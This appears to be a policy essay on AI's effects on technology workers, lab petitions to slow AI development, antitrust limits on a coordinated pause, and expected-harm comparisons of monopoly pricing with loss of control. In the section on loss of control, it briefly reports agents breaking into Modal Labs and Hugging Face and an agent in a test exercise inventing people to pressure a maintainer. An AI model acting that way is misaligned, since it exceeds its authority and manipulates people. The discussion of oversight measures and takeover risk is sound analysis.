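
Employers could hire fewer beginners to cover higher AI prices, but cheap AI also reduces the need for beginners. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), based on interviews with 14 software engineers in South Korea, reports that senior engineers now use AI to do work they once gave to juniors. Juniors learned by doing that work. At the largest American technology firms, new graduates make up 7 per cent of hires, down from 15 per cent before the pandemic, according to figures from the investment firm SignalFire that Minnesota's CareerForce cites.

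Hiring fewer juniors may not cause a shortage of senior engineers for years. Suppose an industry needs 5,000 new senior engineers a year, and a junior takes six years to become one. If the industry hires 20 per cent fewer juniors in 2026, it will be 1,000 senior engineers short in 2032. Existing senior engineers could then earn more, unless AI can also do their work by then.

Engineers who keep their jobs may also lose skills. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites research by Joyner and colleagues suggesting that people may not notice the loss. Thoughtworks warns that a company whose developers leave the code to an agent could end up with nobody who understands the rules its software follows. Thoughtworks sells technology advice, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but a developer who has not traced a fault through the code for two years will be slow to do so when the agent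 is unavailable.

A programmer who has forgotten how to work without AI needs some model, but not necessarily Claude or GPT. As long as several suppliers compete, this dependence on AI gives none of them much power over prices. The risk of rent extraction is greater in the case Narayanan and Kapur describe, where one supplier's agent holds the company's own know-how. A company can reduce that risk by having people regularly review and document what the agent builds, though this takes up some of the time the agent saves.

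### How loss of control would reach technology workers

Technology companies are likely to be among the first victims of agents that act outside their instructions. They hold the computing power, passwords and code that such agents can use, and many let AI systems work inside their networks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Modal Labs, which rents computing power to developers, as well as Hugging Face.

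For staff, an incident of this size means emergency work more than unemployment. Security engineers have to find out what the agents reached, replace stolen passwords and rebuild damaged systems, while other projects wait. A series of such incidents could increase demand for security specialists. Volunteers who maintain public software have no employer to pay them for the extra hours, and they may also face tactics like those in AISI's exercise, where an agent invented people to pressure a maintainer.

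Other companies could lose their tools if a lab or a government suspended a model after an incident. Suppose a team of ten engineers, each paid $200,000 a year, can't use its agents for two weeks. If the engineers can still do 80 per cent of their normal work, the company loses the equivalent of four weeks of one engineer's time, which costs about $15,000. If they can do only 30 per cent, it loses 14 weeks, which costs about $54,000. Dependence on a supplier therefore makes a failure of control more expensive, even if the supplier has never raised its price.

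A larger incident, such as the botnet that Amodei fears, would do harm well beyond the technology industry. Hospitals and banks would lose services too, and some software companies would probably fail before their customers could pay them again. Technology workers have extra reason to worry about AI prices and contained incidents because they bear more of that harm than most people, but extinction would affect them no more than anyone else. Their work can give them influence over that risk, particularly if they work at a lab.

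### What technology workers say

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the employees did not ask for an immediate halt, but asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary.

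A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day has 1,134 signatures.

| Employer | Signatures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 signers a few days later. The early signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code. Recruiters, sales staff and a labour economist signed too.

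The signatures show that concern about control reaches the top of the leading labs, but not what share of staff agree. People chose whether to sign, and far fewer names came from Google than from Anthropic, though Google is a far larger company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the petition's wording, Axios reports, so the petition was not a revolt against management. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names.

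The signers said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration of AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. These people know the technology well, but many may also own shares whose value depends on how governments respond. Their views are weak evidence of what programmers at a bank or freelance testers fear most.

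Jacob Coxon, who signed the July petition, and Daniel Kokotajlo went further by leaving their jobs. People usually give up more by resigning than by signing a petition, so a resignation is better evidence that they mean what they say. But two people can't represent thousands of colleagues, and employees who stay because they consider the danger small rarely make the news.

Lab workers have also objected to what people might do with AI that obeys them. Lee (2026) reports that current and former employees of OpenAI and Google signed a petition in February 2026 against using their companies' AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that can kill without human oversight. Their complaint is more about the concentration of power than about prices or misaligned systems.

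There is less evidence about workers outside the labs. The South Korean interviews describe in detail how juniors lose the chance to learn, but eight juniors and six seniors are too few to show how common the experience is. Developers complained publicly about cost in June 2026, when GitHub began to charge for its Copilot coding tool by the token. Asia Times reports that some used up a month's allowance within hours, and that users called the change a joke. Angry customers are more likely to post than satisfied ones, so the complaints don't show how many developers would rank high prices above loss of control. However, they came from customers who had just seen what the new pricing would cost them, whereas most signers of the July petition worked for companies that charge for AI.

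## Whether safety rules backed by the labs would protect their profits

The lab employees who asked for the means to slow AI down work for companies that could profit from a slowdown. A law that keeps dangerous models off the market can also keep competitors out, and critics suspect that the labs issue their warnings for this purpose. Defenders of the labs answer that the fear is sincere, but a law that results from sincere fear can still raise prices.

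### From compulsory tests to a slower frontier

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that on 10 June 2026 Amodei called for much stronger regulation than Anthropic had supported before. Until then the company had mainly backed transparency laws, which make labs publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. His new proposal would require developers to submit any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power to independent testers, who would check for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release, under a system modeled on aviation safety.

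Three months later, after the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei wanted the labs to slow down as well. His September plan has three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so they could check its safety work and report incidents. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Labs would keep training models but take the time to make each one safe. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei conceded that parts of the second were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

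Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, both responded favourably. But Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, said on 15 September that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would be barriers to entry that protected established firms from challengers. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

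Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Two days after Ferguson spoke, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) revealed that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, well before Amodei's plan.

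According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The administration called this "moat-digging", business slang for building defences against competitors.

The White House was friendlier to placing evaluators inside the labs. Amodei writes that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, he concentrates on legislation. He proposes a federal law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pacing of the frontier. He now describes the second step of his September plan as a joint task for democratic governments and industry.

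In early December, most of these proposals had not been adopted, though Anthropic had voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American legislation had largely stalled. That could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though the White House may resist. Democrats had already published a Senate framework on catastrophic risks and a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

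### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification, including deals between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that labs which agreed to stop developing and releasing models would, on paper, be making such a deal.

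The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on how the labs arrange it. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a safety test, and the other labs are told and stop work on similar models until the danger is dealt with. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement, but a lab that stops alone mainly lets a competitor get ahead. If the labs sign a formal agreement, a court could find it illegal per se. A middle option is for each lab to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. That is easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product.

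A pause works better if the labs commit to it, notify one another, check compliance and punish any lab that breaks it. But those steps would also help a prosecutor prove that the labs had an illegal agreement.

A safety argument might fail even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never dealt with the labs. But a lab's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, whom federal enforcement policy doesn't bind.

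To reduce this risk, the labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, about a specific plan. The two agencies could also publish general guidance. They have opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked them to protect joint safety work. Anthropic had wanted such guidance since at least 2024, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). Guidance would reassure the labs about federal enforcement but would protect them much less against lawsuits by states and private plaintiffs.

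Only Congress could grant a full exemption from antitrust law. An article in Lawfare suggests modelling one on the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Congress could also order the labs to stop whenever a model crossed a defined threshold. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, since a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with anyone, but also the least likely in the near term.

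Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption for labs that agree to slow down. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of them whether such labs need special protection. The most common answer was that they don't, but that guidance would help. One contributor said industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that suppress competition. Another objected to letting officials balance safety against competition, because they could then excuse other cartels for the sake of other social goals. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that the labs already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

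Much of what the labs might do together on safety is far from a cartel. Felstead's longer paper lists joint testing, accident reports and shared computers for safety research. None of these requires a lab to withhold a product, so labs can cooperate a good deal on safety before they need a broad antitrust exemption.

### The case that the labs want a cartel

Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that competition forces each lab to keep spending on better models, because customers leave as soon as a rival has a better one. He asked makers of AI gadgets at a trade show what they would do if their supplier raised its prices, and all of them said they could switch to another with a click. The labs could escape this pressure only by agreeing to stop competing. Such an agreement would normally be illegal, so he suspects that warnings about superintelligence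 are a way to get the government's permission for one.

Doctorow also claims that the labs lose money on every new use of their products. PitchBook's estimate of Anthropic's gross margin contradicts this, but his argument doesn't depend on the claim. He supposes that labs can make money on each use and asks how they could ever stop paying for the next model.

An agreement to cut research could raise the labs' profits without raising prices, so checking prices alone would not reveal the cartel. Imagine two labs that each take in $10 billion a year and spend $5 billion on serving customers and $4 billion on research and training, leaving $1 billion in profit. If one cut its research and training to $1 billion, its profit would rise to $4 billion until customers left for the other lab's better model. If both made the cut, each could keep earning $4 billion, and neither would lose customers to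 the other.

The agreement would fail if other developers caught up. Doctorow puts Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier. If the American labs slowed to half speed and the Chinese developers did not slow down, the gap would close in eight months. The American labs would therefore also need protection from Chinese competitors, which Doctorow thinks they want. Amodei wants to keep restrictions on exports to China. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills meant to restrain China's AI industry.

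China might also catch up more slowly than this calculation implies. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies train partly on the outputs of American models and could steal the algorithms behind them. If American models improved more slowly, there would be less to copy. This is an advantage for people worried about loss of control, because a slowdown in the US would also slow China. Slower Chinese progress would also let a cartel last longer.

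The accusation that the labs want a cartel is in tension with the fear of lock-in. If customers can switch as easily as Doctorow says, the labs have little power over prices today and much to gain from an agreement. But each lab could overcharge its own customers without anyone's permission if switching becomes as expensive as Narayanan and Kapur expect. The two dangers probably affect different customers, since casual users can switch more easily than companies that run many agents.

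Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but argues that a company in a commercial race will put its own interests first when they conflict with safety. As evidence, he says that Amodei's worries led him to call for a slowdown but not to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Anthropic also wants the government to require tests and audits that the company already carries out, which would give it an advantage over competitors that don't.

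Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires banks to admit supervisors, and banks that misbehave face heavy fines. An evaluator invited by a lab has no such power. Karpf adds that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and that an evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money may come from the lab's investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at Enron.

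Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They don't reject safety discussions, and they propose a structure for holding them until Washington has what they consider real leadership, so their position is harder to dismiss than a general suspicion of safety work. If the labs can discuss safety under current law, they should have to explain what else they want to agree on.

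### What sincerity can and can't prove

According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Ferguson doubted that the companies were sincere. Alexander gives reasons to believe them. One is that many researchers with no stake in a lab are just as worried, as the 2024 survey found. Another is that some researchers were willing to give up money to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

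Alexander's second reason is that lab leaders gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, when Amodei wasn't working in technology, he joined a documented discussion of the danger of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in an interview that he feared an arms race and hoped AI organisations would cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs under an international body. Hedley told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the proposal would help the company raise money and win.

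That history is good evidence about Amodei's motives. The idea that critics see as a cartel is at least nine years old, and he promoted it when OpenAI was small and had no dominant position to protect.

The third reason is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", which the events of the autumn partly support. A company that calls its product a threat to humanity gives the government a reason to block its sales and gives evidence to anyone who later sues. The labs' request for an exemption also made the FTC's chairman more suspicious of the regulations they wanted. Quietly lobbying for a technical standard that only a large company could meet would have been a safer way to keep out competitors. But companies sometimes pursue bad strategies, so this is the weakest of the three reasons.

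Alexander's evidence convincingly rebuts the claim that the fear is invented, but it doesn't rebut Karpf, who accepts that Amodei is sincere. It also doesn't show what a particular rule would do. An executive who sincerely believes that only careful companies should build powerful AI will probably think his own company is careful, and may support a rule that excludes most others.

The details of Amodei's November outline are a better guide to its effects than his character, and two of them are less favourable to the labs than one might expect. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed, and that a lab which complied with it should still be liable for harm it carelessly caused. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for one national rule and immunity from lawsuits if it complied. Stanton also reports Amodei's warning that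 large technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, which is close to Karpf's view.

Other details do favour Anthropic. If it already spends $30 million a year on tests and a competitor spends $5 million, a law requiring the full $30 million costs Anthropic nothing extra and the competitor $25 million more a year. But the competitor may have been saving that money by leaving the public at risk. Its added spending would be the same whether the law stopped it from cutting corners or burdened it for no good reason. Which of these the law does depends on whether the tests find dangers that would otherwise reach the public.

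### What each measure would do to both threats

Safety rules differ greatly in how much they help the largest labs.

| Measure | Labs' power over prices | Risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Labs agree among themselves to limit capabilities | Rises, because they no longer have to outspend one another | Falls if outsiders can check compliance and other developers don't catch up |
| Compulsory testing at a fixed cost | Rises slightly, mainly at the expense of smaller developers | Falls for dangers that tests can detect |
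| Restrictions on publishing the strongest models | Rises, because customers lose a cheap alternative | Falls for models that nobody could recall |
| Embedded evaluators | Barely changes | Falls if the law guarantees their access |
| A right to move data and agents to another supplier | Falls | Probably falls slightly, because winning the race is worth less |
| Limits set by government, without talks between firms | Depends on how the government shares out the limit | Falls if the government can measure and enforce it |

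Testing requirements are less of a barrier than critics fear, at least at the frontier. If they cost every developer $20 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.03 per cent of its annual revenue, based on its third-quarter sales. A developer with $600 million in revenue and a 10 per cent profit margin would lose a third of its profit. But a company that wants to challenge Anthropic directly may have to spend $1 billion on training, and another $20 million would rarely stop it.

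Some bills exempt developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue, as a second article in Lawfare notes, though start-ups dispute that this spares them. A large customer might, for example, demand the same test reports from a small supplier as from a big one. Amodei's June proposal uses computing power instead of revenue to decide which developers are covered, so it would include a new company that trained a very large model before it had any sales. This makes sense for safety, since a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. Publicly funding new entrants' tests would remove most of the harm to competition.

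The power to block a release matters more than the fee. An official who can delay one lab's model for six months can drive its customers to another lab. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and wants protection against political favouritism. Published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal would help, especially for companies without political connections in Washington.

Embedded evaluators do little harm to competition because they don't limit what anyone can sell. An evaluator who moves between labs could carry commercial secrets, which would make it easier for competitors to coordinate. The more serious problem, which Karpf raises, is that a lab can ignore or dismiss evaluators it has invited. A law could guarantee their access, require all the labs to fund them through a levy, and bar them from taking a job at a lab for some time afterwards. Even then, *Putting Pacing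 Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) doubts that evaluators could follow what was happening if AI systems built their successors quickly.

### The trade-off over open models

The two goals conflict most over restrictions on open-weight models. Open models hold down the labs' prices, and Hugging Face needed one to investigate the July attack. But a developer can't recall published weights, and anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards. Leicht worries that an open model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos could appear while defenders are still dealing with Mythos itself.

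Delaying open models would cost less than banning them. Suppose a lab earns an extra $100 million a month from a new ability until an open model matches it, which normally takes six months. If a law held back open models with that ability for six more months, the lab would earn another $600 million, and defenders would have twice as long to repair the weaknesses that such a model could exploit. Most of the $600 million would be a transfer from customers to the lab, so society as a whole would lose less than that. The delay is probably worth it for a model that could help people attack hospitals or power stations, but for one that only writes good advertisements, it would raise prices without making anyone safer.

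A rule must also reach the people it is meant to stop. American law can prevent an American company from publishing its weights, but it can't withdraw a Chinese model that people have already downloaded. If Congress banned American companies from using Chinese models, those companies would have to buy from the labs, while criminals and hostile governments could keep using the Chinese ones. Such a ban might still be justified for military systems, where a hidden fault could be disastrous. But a ban covering every business would give the labs much of the protection that Doctorow accuses them of seeking, and would do little to prevent a loss of control.

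Limits on release are therefore easier to justify than limits on use, particularly if the release limits apply only to models that have shown dangerous abilities in tests, and end once defenders have had time to prepare. Labs should not decide which open models are too dangerous, because they would be ruling on their competitors.

### Limits without a deal between the labs

If a government set the pace of AI development, the labs would not need an antitrust exemption. Leicht distinguishes three ways to do this. Input limits restrict the resources used to make AI more capable, such as computing power. Safety gates require a lab to meet a standard before it continues. Speed limits cap progress in a given period. He would use all three in sequence. He warns that politicians without a workable plan in a crisis may simply shut down a lab or two, which would slow AI but also leave the remaining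 labs with fewer competitors.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for an input limit. Each lab would record how it uses its computing power and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. A cap would limit the share of computing power that the lab could use to make its models more capable.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
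|---|---|---|
| Research to increase capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The lab in this example would have 2.7 times as much computing power for its customers. If several labs had that much more to sell and still competed for business, prices would probably fall. People usually expect a limit on output to raise prices, but this limit applies to research, not sales. The labs would also save less on research than in a cartel, because they would still be paying for the computers.

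But the plan could shut out new companies. A start-up without customers uses nearly all its computers for research. If labs could use only 15 per cent of their chips for research on capabilities, a lab with a million chips could use 150,000, while a newcomer with 20,000 could use only 3,000 and might have no use for the rest. An established lab that wanted 1,000 more chips for this research would have to own almost 6,700 more, which creates the same incentive to build unneeded capacity that Krueger found in import licensing. Exempting small developers would help newcomers, and auctioning research permits would give the public some of the limit's value.

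Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. Labs could also get around the cap by labelling profitable work as safety work, since much safety research makes models more useful. Leicht considers input limits fairly easy to evade for this sort of reason. The audits would be worth having even without a cap, since no lab can trust a competitor's promise to slow down unless somebody can check it.

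Whoever sets the limit could also come under the labs' influence. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give the task to a citizens' assembly independent of both the labs and national governments. The labs would find it harder to win over ordinary people chosen for one assembly than officials who may later want a job in the industry. But an assembly might take months to reach a decision, and governments would still have to enforce it, because an assembly can't inspect a data centre or fine a company.

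Rules that help customers switch suppliers avoid most of these difficulties. A right to take data, agents and working procedures along makes lock-in less profitable, without requiring anyone to judge which models are dangerous. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that competition rules set in advance are likely to work better in AI than antitrust cases brought afterwards. A right to switch would probably ease the race between the labs only a little, because they also compete for prestige and military contracts. It would also do nothing to stop a misaligned model from escaping.

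The right to switch would matter more during a slowdown. Labs that no longer competed to release the best model would have more reason to make money from their existing customers. Felstead wants any legal protection for joint safety work to carry conditions that keep labs from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. Congress could require that labs never discuss prices or customers, that a government official attend their meetings, that they publish what they agree, and that the protection expire after a year unless Congress renews it. It could also make customers' right to switch a condition of the protection. A lab that wanted a slowdown only for safety would lose little by accepting.

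## Comparing the expected harm of the two

A right to switch suppliers and a limit on the speed of AI research compete for the same political attention, so it matters which harm is larger. Expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens, puts both on one scale. But the method doesn't supply the probability or the loss, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the method doesn't provide an agreed value for humanity's future. Monopoly harm is easier to quantify, though economists disagree about what to include.

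### How economists measure monopoly harm

Suppose that buyers spend $1 trillion a year on AI at prices 50 per cent above the competitive level, and that they would buy 50 per cent more at the competitive price. These figures are illustrative and don't describe the labs' actual margins. If a unit of AI would cost $1 in a competitive market, including a normal return on training, buyers pay $1.50 and buy 667 billion units instead of 1,000 billion.

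Buyers overpay by $0.50 on each of the 667 billion units they still buy each year, which transfers about $333 billion a year from them to sellers.

Buyers also go without 333 billion units. The keenest of them would have paid almost $1.50 for one of these units and the least keen just over $1. If demand follows a straight line, the missing units would have been worth an average of 25 cents more than they cost to supply. The lost value is therefore about $83 billion a year, and nobody gains it. On a graph it forms a triangle, which economists name after Arnold Harberger.

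Harberger used such triangles in 1954 to estimate the cost of monopoly in American manufacturing in the late 1920s. He compared profit rates in 73 industries, treated the average as competitive, and read higher or lower rates as a sign that prices were too high or too low (Wellford 2009, *Introduction to Harberger's Monopoly and Resource Allocation*). He put the loss at less than 0.1 per cent of national income, which amazed even him.

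Harberger's result was small partly because the lost value shrinks faster than the overcharge, and his overcharges averaged only about 6 per cent. In the AI example, halving the overcharge to 25 per cent cuts the transfer from $333 billion to $208 billion, but it cuts the lost value from $83 billion to $21 billion.

Recent estimates are much larger. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, found that American firms' average markup over marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent. Not all of this markup is rent. Baqaee and Farhi (2020), in *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium*, estimate that removing the distortions caused by large and uneven markups would raise American productivity by about 15 per cent, though they warn that their data are imperfect.

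Markups can also compound when one firm sells an input to another, as AI labs often do. If a software company's only cost is AI, and both it and the lab add a 50 per cent markup, customers pay 2.25 times the competitive price. An estimate based on a single deadweight-loss triangle would leave out part of that harm.

Tullock added the resources that firms use up in winning the transfer. *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner, 1974) works out the extreme case, in which firms spend all the profit they expect from a monopoly on competing for it, so the whole transfer is wasted. The total harm in the AI example is then $333 billion plus $83 billion, or about $417 billion when added before rounding. Posner compares this to theft, where the property only changes hands but thieves spend time stealing and owners spend money on locks.

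Posner's extreme case requires that the spending produce nothing useful, so it covers lobbying for a licence but not most work on better models. The harm in the example is therefore between $83 billion and $417 billion a year, depending on how the labs pursue their rents. Posner also warns against using profits to detect monopoly, because the cost of winning a monopoly can absorb them. A lab with normal profits may therefore still be overcharging.

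### The break-even probability

Dividing the yearly harm from overcharging by the damage from one loss-of-control event gives the yearly probability at which the two threats do equal expected harm. Stix and colleagues use economic damage as a proxy for severity, and their scenarios range from about $3 billion for a cyber incident to about $543 trillion for extinction. The table adds two illustrative cases: an incident costing $300 billion and the death of all 340 million Americans, valued at $10 million each.

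| Loss of control | Loss | Break-even, counting only lost value ($83 billion) | Break-even, counting the transfer too ($417 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incident | $3 billion | 28 incidents a year | 139 incidents a year |
| Large incident | $300 billion | 28% a year | More than one a year |
| Extinction, by economic damage | $543 trillion | 1 in 6,500 a year | 1 in 1,300 a year |
| Death of all Americans | $3,400 trillion | 1 in 41,000 a year | 1 in 8,200 a year |

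Which threat is larger depends on what kind of loss of control people have in mind. An incident costing $300 billion, about the size of the botnet that Amodei fears, would have to happen more than once every four years to do as much harm as the lost purchases alone. If the transfer also counts as harm, even one such incident a year would do less harm than rent-seeking.

Even a small probability of extinction can make loss of control the larger threat. If the whole transfer from rent-seeking counts as harm, loss of control is still the larger threat if it is about as likely as a road accident to kill an average American this year. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that about 41,000 people a year die on American roads, or roughly 1 in 8,300.

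The superforecasters' median estimate, a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year if the risk is constant. That lies between the two thresholds in the last row, so two people who accept this estimate can rank the threats differently if only one of them counts the transfer as harm. The AI specialists' estimate of 3 per cent comes to about 1 in 2,600 a year, which is above both thresholds.

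*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 AI risks on a single scale. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who could see one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave "dangerous capabilities", which covers both misuse and misalignment, a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and competition between developers a 16.6 per cent chance. They still put the concentration of power above 10 per cent even assuming that governments and companies took practical precautions.

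On these figures, the ranking depends on whether the catastrophe means more than $100 billion in losses or more than a million deaths, since it could be either. A 21.5 per cent chance over five years is about 4.7 per cent a year. If the catastrophe costs $100 billion, the expected harm is about $5 billion a year, far less than the overcharging in the example. If it kills a million people, counting each death as $10 million, the expected harm is about $470 billion a year, more than the overcharging.

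### Whether the value of a life extends to extinction

Governments base the figure of $10 million on what people would pay to reduce a small risk of death, not on what someone would pay to avoid certain death. Shulman and Thornley explain that US agencies mainly study the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers would each give up $1,000 a year to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

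Multiplying that figure by 340 million Americans gives more than 100 times the yearly output of the United States. Nobody could pay that sum, but the break-even calculation requires only that an average American would give up about $245 a year to remove a risk of 1 in 41,000. People make similar choices when they buy safer cars.

People may not value a shared risk in the same way as a private one. The wage studies measure how workers value the risk of dying while everyone else lives on. Many people would probably pay more to prevent extinction, because it would also kill their children and end everything they hoped to leave behind.

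Covid-19 provides a rough check, since it was a large risk that everyone faced together. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. At current incomes that is about $3,400 a person, which implies a value of only $1.1 million per life. Using that value would raise the break-even probability from 1 in 41,000 to about 1 in 4,600. But Americans might have been willing to give up more than they did, and their response removed only part of the risk.

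The size of the loss also depends on what a misaligned superintelligence would do. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that economists usually assume such a system would harm people, without considering what it would gain by helping or harming them. If half of all AI takeovers left people alive and well, the expected number of deaths would halve.

### Small probabilities

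Expected harm can give a tiny chance of a vast loss the same weight as a near-certain smaller one. The philosopher David Thorstad, a leading critic of calculations that rank extinction above everything else, lists several reasons people reject gambles with tiny odds and vast stakes in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). These include aversion to risk, aversion to ambiguous odds, and opposition to "fanaticism", the view that enormous stakes should decide a choice however improbable they are.

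A yearly chance of 1 in 41,000 isn't so small that acting on it would be fanatical. People fasten a seat belt for a single journey, when the risk is far lower. The lack of evidence is a more serious difficulty. Officials can count road deaths, but nobody has data that could distinguish a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 4,000 from one of 1 in 400,000, and the ranking of the two threats in the example changes between those figures.

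This uncertainty doesn't justify using the lower figure. Someone who thinks both estimates equally likely to be right should use their average, about 1 in 8,000. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected harm is about $430 billion a year, almost all of it from the higher estimate. A person who dislikes ambiguous odds might refuse to average the two. Thorstad treats that attitude as a reason not to risk money on prevention, but it could equally justify not taking a risk on the technology.

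### People who are not yet born

The calculation so far counts only people alive today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even if humanity never left Earth, 10 million billion people could live here over the next billion years. Valuing each of those lives at $10 million would lower the break-even probability to about 1 in 1.2 trillion, so almost any risk of extinction would outweigh almost any amount of overcharging.

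Thorstad thinks such calculations contain three mistakes. One is treating survival for a billion years as something people today can secure. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of humanity lasting that long would require the risk of extinction to stay below about two in a million in every century.

Another mistake is to ignore everything else that could end humanity. If each century brings a 20 per cent risk from all causes, people can expect about four more centuries, or 40 billion lives at 10 billion a century. If the risk is 1 per cent, they can expect about 99 centuries, or nearly a trillion lives. Oddly, this means that the more dangerous someone thinks the future is, the less valuable it is to prevent any one catastrophe, because another would probably follow.

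The third mistake is to assume that the population will stay large. Birth rates are falling, and Thorstad cites projections in which only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. If future lives outnumbered present ones by four to one and counted equally, the break-even probability would fall from 1 in 41,000 to about 1 in 200,000. That strengthens the case for putting extinction first, but not enough to make every other concern trivial.

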